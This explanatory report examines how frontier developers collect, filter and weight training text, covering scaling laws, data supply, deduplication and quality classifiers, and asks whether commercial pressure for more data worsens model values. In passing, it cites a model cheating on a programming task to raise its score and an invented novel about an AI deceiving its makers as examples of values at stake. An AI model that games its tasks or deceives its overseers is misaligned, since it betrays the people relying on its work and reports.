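# More training data or better training data: the incentives of frontier AI developers and the effect on model values

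## How text becomes a model, and three meanings of "curation"

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by running an enormous amount of writing through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually changing those numbers until the network predicts the writing well. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks. At every stage the developer chooses which text to use. That choice affects what the model can do, and it may also affect how the model behaves towards the people who rely on it. This report examines the claim that commercial incentives push developers towards more data and away from careful selection, and that this makes models' values worse.

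### Tokens, prediction and loss

A model processes text in units called tokens. A token can be a byte, a character, a piece of a word or something larger (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens.

During training, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss measures the model's error. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is zero if p is 1, about 0.7 if p is 0.5, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Researchers often convert it into perplexity,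 which is e raised to the loss.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the full training history of six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Late in the first phase of the largest run, the loss averaged 0.88, a perplexity of about 2.4, or roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. The team then moved to a mix with more web text, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next hundred steps. The team cautions against comparing the two figures directly because the data had changed, and loss depends on the text as well as on the model.

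Developers still treat loss on a fixed test text as a basic measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and he proposes that the industry use perplexity as a common measure. OpenAI released its own perplexity figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so the figures measure only capability. The formula for loss doesn't measure values either, because a model gets the same credit for predicting a cruel sentence as for predicting a kind one.

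### Where the text comes from

Early language models needed so little text that people could vouch for it. *Data, Data, and Data*, a lecture by Held, who worked on pretraining data for Meta's Llama models, traces how this changed. In 2018, Google trained BERT on about 3 billion tokens of unfiltered text from Wikipedia and books. A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. GPT-3 needed about 400 billion tokens, so OpenAI turned to Common Crawl.

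Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Most pretraining text now comes from this archive. Albalak and colleagues put it at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, and it keeps growing. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, with about a third of the pages at addresses new to the archive. Held estimates that the whole archive contains about 100 trillion tokens and calls most of it "garbage (or worse)".

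The archive is also not a random sample of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive's crawler started from a list of addresses that volunteers had suggested, and that its contents lean towards English and towards wikis, news sites and blogs. The paper also cites an audit that found a great deal of hate speech and sexually explicit material. A developer who used the whole archive would therefore still be using somebody's selection, though one made without a model's character in mind.

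### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. It took over 90 per cent of the computing for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how the team prepared the web pages. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rules against spam, adult sites, stray symbols, heavy repetition, extreme length and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, or about 8 trillion tokens. The team sorted these documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, then decided how often each group should appear in the training data. In one example, the lowest-graded 40 per cent of pages are left out and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

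The web text that the model was trained on came from 3.15 billion documents, about one in eighty of those the team started with. It made up 76 per cent of the pretraining mix, and academic papers, code and mathematics made up nearly all the rest. The team considered a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough tokens to affect capabilities at that scale, and left small collections, however valuable, for a later stage.

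Adding text can be as large a decision as discarding it. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic, meaning the developers generated them, mostly with other models. They include written-out reasoning for some 250 million mathematics problems, and the team did not check those solutions against reference answers. The team argued that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that strict checking would discard these and make the data less varied. The team also added short quizzes to its best web pages, with questions about the page itself, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, and used an ordinary program to produce the answers.

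Midtraining comes next. The model still predicts the next token of documents, but the developer chooses the documents more narrowly. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, describes the stage as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". The model's developers drew 600 billion tokens for this stage from a pool of 2.86 trillion.

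For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens at this stage. Less than a quarter came from high-quality Common Crawl pages. Much of the rest was synthetic or rewritten, including mathematics problems, code, Reddit discussions turned into flashcards, and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Commercial developers make similar choices. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple followed 6.3 trillion tokens of pretraining with another trillion that gave less weight to low-quality web pages and more to code and mathematics.

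Post-training changes the form of the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample conversations. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score for the result. The developer must choose the sample conversations, the judges and the tasks. The group of judges can be small. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build its preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

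The amount of text falls steeply from each stage to the next. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for Olmo 3 and for another open model, whose post-training dataset is called SmolTalk2. The largest K2-Horizon model is a third example.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining, including long documents | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion tokens | 150 billion | 45 billion |
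| Model trained on SmolTalk2 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (fine-tuning only) |

Post-training accounts for less than 1 per cent of the tokens in the first two rows and about 2 per cent in the last. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because a small amount of text in the right format can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

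The leading companies publish much less. Anthropic's *claude fable 5* (2026), the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, lists public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data, with deduplication and classification to clean them, but gives no quantities. Anthropic says it then used post-training to make an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should behave and why. Albalak and colleagues complain that only a few organisations know how to select data well, and that many of them do not share what they know. The open models are the best available guide to the mechanics, but they may be a poor guide to what a company under competitive pressure does.

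### Two claims in one

The argument against commercial incentives makes two claims. The capability claim is that developers get more capable models, and so more revenue, from adding text than from choosing it carefully, and that they act accordingly. The values claim is that a model trained on the resulting data has worse values than one trained on carefully chosen text would have.

"Values" here means the priorities that a model shows in its choices and advice. Examples include whether it tells a user an unwelcome truth, whether it cheats on a programming task when cheating would raise its score, and how much weight it gives to a stranger whom the user's plan would hurt. Researchers can test for these priorities by putting the model in such situations and recording what it does. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or an inner life.

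The capability claim and the values claim need different evidence. Testing the capability claim means comparing training runs that use more text with runs that use better text, and looking at what companies pay for. Testing the values claim requires models that differ only in their training text, so that their conduct can be compared. Either claim could hold without the other. A company might select its data carefully for mathematics and code but never consider the character shown in the text. The capability claim would then be wrong about that company, but the worry about values would remain. Or a company might train on nearly everything and still produce a well-behaved model, if post-training were strong enough to override what the model had learned earlier.

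The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on only one web document in eighty, which counts against the crudest version of the charge, that developers use the web unsorted. But most of the discarded documents were spam, duplicates or in other languages, and the team chose its mix of topics by how well small models did on tests of ability. It also blocked adult sites and screened academic files for private information, but Ettinger and colleagues describe no other step in pretraining that selects text for the values it might teach. Olmo 3 therefore shows that a developer can filter text heavily without selecting much for values. Because the Allen Institute is a non-profit, its choices are weak evidence about the effects of commercial pressure.

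### What "curation" can mean

Practitioners use "curation" loosely. Held uses it for the step after collection and filtering, when a developer decides how much of each dataset to use, while others mean the whole process. The formal definition of data selection in Albalak and colleagues is more helpful because it does not fix the objective. A selection function takes a raw dataset and an objective, and returns a dataset such that a model trained on it scores as well as possible on that objective. The aims they list include better performance, lower cost, reliable test scores, and less bias and toxicity.

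Three ways of filling the blank matter for the dispute:

- Curation for quality selects, weights or rewrites text so that a model becomes more capable for the same amount of computing.
- Curation for safety removes, rewrites or labels text that carries dangerous knowledge or harmful content.
- Curation for values chooses or writes text so that a model acquires particular values and dispositions.

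Four invented documents show how the three meanings of curation differ. The first is a racist pamphlet, well organised and written in polished prose. Curation for quality would probably keep it, since it reads like the published writing that such selection favours. Curation for safety would remove it as harmful content, and curation for values would aim to keep a model from absorbing its outlook.

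The next text is a forum reply to a frightened stranger. It is short, rambling and badly spelt, but patient and kind. A developer selecting for quality would likely drop it. Ziems and colleagues note that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. The writer's background may therefore also count against the reply. Yet the reply contains nothing dangerous and is a good example of how to treat a person in distress.

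An accurate virology paper is close to ideal material for making a model more capable, but curation for safety would remove it if it also explained how to make a virus spread more easily. Curation for values would leave it in, because its authors report their results honestly.

The last document is a novel about an artificial intelligence that deceives its makers and turns on them. Selection for quality would keep it because it is long and well written, and selection for safety would keep it because it would not teach anyone to build a weapon. Whether selection for values should keep it depends on whether training on stories about treacherous machines makes a model more likely to act like one, which has to be tested by experiment.

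| Document | Quality | Safety | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist pamphlet, well written | keep | drop | drop |
| Forum reply, clumsy but kind | drop | keep | keep |
| Virology paper, accurate | keep | drop | keep |
| Novel about a treacherous AI | keep | keep | disputed |

No two columns match. A developer who applied all three standards strictly would drop the pamphlet, the reply and the paper, and possibly the novel about the treacherous machine too. These cases are invented, so they don't show how often the standards conflict across trillions of tokens. A developer also has options besides keeping or dropping a text. It could label the pamphlet as hateful, correct the spelling in the reply, cut the dangerous passage from the paper, and add stories in which the machine keeps its word.

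## What more data buys

The developers of Olmo 3 discarded most of the web and still trained on almost six trillion tokens, about two thousand times what Google had used for BERT in 2018. Training on that much text became normal because researchers showed around 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows and as it trains on more text. A developer can therefore train a few dozen small models, fit a curve to their losses, and forecast the result of a run that uses a thousand times as much compute. Developers could not forecast the benefit of choosing text more carefully in this way.

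### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, published the first widely used version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of compute. Each doubling of one of these reduces the loss by a constant proportion, as long as the others aren't limiting the model. They advised spending most extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released the same year, on 300 billion tokens from a somewhat larger collection. That is fewer than two tokens for each of its 175 billion parameters.

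Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had used about the same compute to train an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the industry's rule of thumb.

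The two papers may disagree partly because Kaplan's team left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of its count, and these make up a large share of a small model. The Chinchilla advice has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and reached the same advice.

### One doubling, worked through

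Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly.
- A and α fix the penalty for a model of limited size.
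- B and β fix the penalty for a limited amount of text.

The published values of these constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. The researchers, at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, noticed that DeepMind's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Part of the error came from rounding. The rest came from the fitting program, which had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula agrees with the 20:1 rule:

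L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with N at 70 billion and D at 1.4 trillion, the penalty for limited size is 0.0815 and the penalty for limited text is 0.0752, which gives a loss of 1.974. Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens without changing the model's size lowers the text penalty to 0.0583 and the loss to 1.957, a fall of 0.017, or slightly under 1 per cent. Perplexity falls from 7.20 to 7.08.

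A standard approximation for training compute in FLOP is 6 × N × D. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter. The original run therefore needs 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the longer one 1.18 × 10^24, so the developer doubles the compute to lower the loss by 0.017. Doubling the data again, to 5.6 trillion tokens, would add twice as much compute as the first doubling did and lower the loss by only 0.013. Even unlimited text could lower this model's loss by no more than 0.075 from the original run.

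These figures are rough, because a run of 1.4 trillion tokens is much larger than any in the experiments and the standard error of B is more than half of B itself. With DeepMind's original constants, the gain from the same doubling would be 0.025, which is 50% more. Such sensitivity is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

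In the formula, D only counts tokens, so a token of spam adds as much as a token of a physics textbook. The quality of the text can enter only through the constants, which Hoffmann's team estimated for one particular mix. If a developer found text that lowered B by 22 per cent, the predicted loss would fall by as much as it does when D doubles, with no extra compute. It is doubtful that real improvements in data act on B this simply, but quality clearly does affect the results. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better. A scaling law measures the return on quantity while quality stays fixed, so it doesn't support the idea that quantity matters more than quality.

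### Why developers train past the ratio

The 20:1 rule only covers how to reach the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. The optimum is rather flat. Starting again from Chinchilla, a developer could use the doubled compute in several ways and get nearly the same loss from each, according to the corrected formula.

| Use of the doubled compute | Parameters | Tokens | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
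| All on text | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0168 |
| All on a larger model | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0175 |
| Split between both | 99 billion | 1.98 trillion | 0.0182 |

In theory, the split gives the lowest loss, by about one thousandth. But the 99-billion-parameter model costs 40 per cent more per token to run than the 70-billion one, for as long as the company offers it. A company with many customers would therefore usually train the smaller model on the extra text.

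By the same formula, a model half of Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, can reach the same loss of 1.974 if it is trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it takes 30 per cent more compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves 70 billion operations on every token. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, these savings outweigh the extra training compute.

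Meta made this choice in 2024 with its smallest Llama 3 model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that the leading companies train their models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Smaller models are cheaper to run, both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning, when a model has to generate enormous numbers of attempts at its tasks.

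The clearest link between revenue and demand for text is the cost of serving customers. It pushes developers towards smaller models, which need more training tokens to reach the same loss as larger ones. Those tokens have to be useful text, and developers would need fewer of them if the model learned more from each one.

### The limit on supply

A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. At a hundred times that ratio it needs 200 trillion, twice Held's estimate for everything in Common Crawl. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) put the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for discarding poor text and repeating good text. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be training on a dataset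 as large as the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The interval is so wide that the largest companies may already be near the limit or may have years left. A strict quality filter can also shrink the supply a great deal.

Repetition stretches it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured by how much in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with runs of up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. Up to about four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as new text. Beyond that the returns fell away, and eventually more passes added nothing. The researchers replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

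D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15.4. Applying the formula to a few cases gives the value of a repeated dataset as a multiple of its size.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| unlimited | 16.4 |

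By this formula, showing the best pages seven times, as in the Olmo 3 example, wastes only about a seventh of the compute. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the developer repeats the whole dataset, and in that example most pages appear less often. Forty passes take forty times the compute of one pass but bring only fifteen times the benefit. A developer can therefore train on a small, carefully chosen collection by repeating it, but only up to a point.

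Those returns depend on the method of training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They started with 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, more passes over the text and larger models lowered the loss at first and then raised it, because the models began to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The usual protection against this is weight decay, which constantly pulls a model's parameters towards zero. The best strength was 30 times the normal one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

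The team then trained several models independently on the same tokens and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further than enlarging a single model could. By extending the fitted curves to unlimited compute, they estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination. Running many models would take a lot of compute, so they trained one model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group. It kept 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging.

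If a gain of that size held for the largest models, a developer with compute to spare could discard four fifths of its text without loss, and selective training would become far more practical. But 200 million tokens is one seven-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the advantage persists with more text, but they extrapolate far beyond the data. The advantage also depends on plentiful compute, which a company that has to ration its chips between training and paying customers may not think it has.

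Developers can also generate new text with models, as the K2-Horizon team did. Patel and Han consider the value of synthetic text an open question. They think it is crucial because there is no second internet to draw on, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far.

### The loss record of 2026

One would expect progress in pretraining to slow as supply tightens and each doubling helps less. For some years it seemed to, judging by Pachocki's record of OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pretraining). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), on overfeed.news, lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2's loss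 was little different from GPT-4's, though it came almost three years later. After GPT-5.2, losses fell much faster.

Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record. They put the fall at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, which gives the sevenfold figure. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Thirteen models is a small sample, and the steep line is based on less than a year of data.

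Steady growth in compute cannot explain such a bend. Under a power law, each doubling of compute improves performance less than the last, so if a company doubled its compute at regular intervals, its curve would flatten. Either OpenAI's spending on pretraining jumped, or its methods or text improved, or the measurement is misleading.

One explanation of the first kind is fairly mundane. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research and hardware at once. If so, the steep line largely reflects OpenAI making up for delayed progress. The arithmetic fits reasonably well, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years averages about 0.06 a year, well above the slow line's rate and well below the fast line's. gw treats this as the default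 explanation but does not claim it is definitely true.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is what one would expect if a stall peculiar to OpenAI exaggerated the bend, but it also suggests that the stall doesn't fully explain it. The companies used different test texts, so their figures can't be compared directly.

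Measurement is a smaller worry. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for that. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code behind the figures is small. The Don't Worry About the Vase post covers both points and describes an artefact as an unlikely explanation for the curve.

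Loss also doesn't measure everything a developer can sell. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Developers therefore made rapid commercial progress by other means during the years when loss was flat.

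### How much of the gain came from better text?

OpenAI's chart is not enough to answer this, because it gives only a loss and a date for each model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the data but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That plot would separate the effect of using more compute from the effect of using it better, but it would not separate the effect of better text from the effects of better model designs and training methods.

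Another difficulty is that the test sample is code, so a developer could lower the loss by raising the share of code in the training mix, even if every other kind of text stayed the same or got worse. Raschka gives deciding how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. This is a commercially sensible choice about data, but it is very different from selecting text for the character it might give a model.

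Patel and Han ran a small-scale version of the experiment that would settle the question. They took a published model recipe and a published collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. At the largest scale they tested, 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and improvements in models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so newer text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

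The 2025 collections are both larger and better filtered than the 2019 one, but at this scale the difference in results probably comes from the quality and variety of the text rather than the amount. A run of 10^19 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio trains a model of about 290 million parameters on fewer than 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already held about 9 billion, so the run would have ended before using all of it once.

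Patel and Han's largest run, however, used about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. They suspect that better data matters less to large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also argue that improved model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. To get a comparable answer for the models behind the 2026 record, OpenAI would have to train its older recipes on its newer text and its newer recipes on its older text, then publish the losses.

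## What counts as quality, and how filters select for it

The newer collections that did so well in Patel and Han's experiment come largely from the same web as the older ones. They are better mainly because the software that sorts web pages has improved. A modern pipeline is a series of programs, most of which discard part of the data they receive. Developers choose the programs by training small models on the output and comparing the models' test scores.

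Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a very large public comparison of this kind in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). They extracted the text of every page Common Crawl had collected before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. That is more than twice Held's estimate for the whole archive, and part of the gap may come from duplicates still in the pool. Their final recommended dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, about one in every 63 in the pool.

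Entrants to DCLM vary only the training text. The model design, training program and number of tokens are fixed at each of five scales, with models of between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters. DCLM then scores each model on 53 tests. The main score, CORE, averages 22 of them, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100. Li's team ran 416 experiments. When it tried ten methods at several scales, the results for models with 2.8 billion parameters correlated at 0.98 with those for 6.9 billion, so a developer can compare filters with fairly little compute. The team lacked the compute to measure properly how much scores vary from run to run, and gaps of a few tenths of a point probably mean little.

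### From raw page to clean text

A web page arrives as HTML, code in which the article sits among menus, adverts and buttons. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text versions, but these keep much of the clutter. Li and colleagues compared them with the output of two free programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, which try to extract only the main content. Models with 1.4 billion parameters had a CORE score of 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text, 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura. Better extraction alone raised the score by over three points, before anyone had decided which pages were good.

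The next step is to filter by language. A small classifier uses short sequences of letters to estimate how likely the page is to be in each of 176 languages. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) dropped every page whose most likely language scored below 0.65, then kept only the English pages. This filter and a blocklist of mainly adult and fraudulent sites together left 48 per cent of the documents.

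Rule-based filters compute simple statistics about a page. A stop-word rule discards pages that lack ordinary words such as "the", "of" and "with", because these pages are usually lists of keywords or symbols. Repetition rules discard pages that repeat the same lines or phrases too often. For RefinedWeb, Penedo's team also deleted individual lines such as "3 likes", and discarded the whole page if such lines made up more than 5 per cent of it.

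People used to find such rules by reading bad pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, searched more systematically. The team, at the AI company Hugging Face, computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse batch of pages from the same crawl. It picked 16 thresholds that separated the two batches, then trained models to test them. Three proved worth keeping. They drop a page in any of these cases:

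- 12 per cent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation.
- A tenth or more of its characters are in duplicated lines.
- About two thirds or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, the three rules removed 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 per cent. They would also remove a page of poetry with short lines.

Then the developer removes duplicates. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so most teams use a shortcut such as MinHash. The program breaks a page into overlapping sequences of five words and runs them through a set of hash functions, which turn each sequence into a number. For each function it keeps only the smallest number. Two pages get the same smallest number with a probability equal to s, the share of their five-word sequences that they have in common. For FineWeb, the team used 112 functions in 14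 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The chance of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages that share half their sequences have a 5 per cent chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77 per cent if they share three quarters, and to almost 100 per cent if they share nine tenths. The program keeps one page at random from each cluster of duplicates.

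The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 of its Common Crawl snapshots at once, working back from the newest. This deleted up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. To find out why, the team took a 2013 snapshot and trained one model on the text that had been kept and another on the text that had been deleted. The model trained on the deleted text did better, which showed that removing duplicates had selected for worse text. The pages that were kept contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that pages worth keeping online were still there in later crawls, so the program removed their 2013 copies and left pages that had not stayed online. When the team removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens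 remained and the scores rose.

### Scoring what is left

After these steps, the text is mostly readable English, but much of it is dull or shallow. Developers then score each page and keep the highest-scoring ones.

Perplexity filters are the oldest of the model-based methods. In CCNet, a pipeline used for several public datasets, a very simple language model trained on Wikipedia measures how predictable each page is. The developer keeps the pages with low perplexity, meaning the most predictable ones, because their wording is most like Wikipedia's. The method takes little compute and works reasonably well. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a comparison in which it beat more complicated measures.

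A classifier filter learns from examples of good and ordinary text. For GPT-3, OpenAI used the Reddit-linked pages from GPT-2's training data, Wikipedia and books as good examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl as ordinary ones. The classifier counts words and short phrases, gives each a weight, and turns the total into a probability that the page came from the good set. OpenAI then sampled pages at random, favouring high scores but letting some low-scoring pages through to limit the effect of the classifier's biases, as *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains.

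Li and colleagues tested seven ways to score or thin out pages that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, again with 1.4-billion-parameter models.

| Method | CORE score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb rules only | 27.5 |
| Keep the 20 per cent of pages with the best link ranking | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on page embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | 27.2 |
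| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep pages with low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Keep pages on which a small model is most confident | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best-performing method, fastText, is a simple program that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Three of the more elaborate methods did no better than the rules alone.

The choice of good examples mattered more than the type of classifier. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 35.7 when fastText filtered their training data using Wikipedia as the good examples, and 37.5 when it used an approximation of OpenAI's mix. They scored 41.0 when the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. By this measure, the best web text resembles a clear answer to a question.

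The team kept the top-scoring tenth of pages. If those pages were of average length, about 38 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens reached the classifier, so the earlier steps had removed about five sixths. Models trained on the top 15 or 20 per cent scored lower, although the best cut-off depends on how much compute the developer has. The team then added code and mathematics and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times the compute. In a smaller run, removing pages that contained MMLU questions did not lower the score, so the filter had not raised it simply by letting in the exam questions.

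The FineWeb team defined quality as usefulness for teaching. It asked Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's larger models, to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The team told the model to focus on primary and middle school, because otherwise it favoured highly technical pages. Rating all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with Llama would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. Running the classifier took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. Training models of 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised their MMLU score from 33 to 37 per cent and their score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent.

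A single quality rating can hide differences between several qualities. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered 496 million German web pages for three of them separately. The coherence filter, which tests only whether the text flows naturally, kept 61 per cent of the pages. The filter for information value (facts and substance) kept 9 per cent, and the filter for educational quality kept 6 per cent. They trained models of 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller sets to reach that total. The average score over six tests was 34.4 for a random sample, 36.5 for coherent pages, 38.0 for informative ones and 38.6 for educational ones. Pages that passed all three filters did best, at 39.2.

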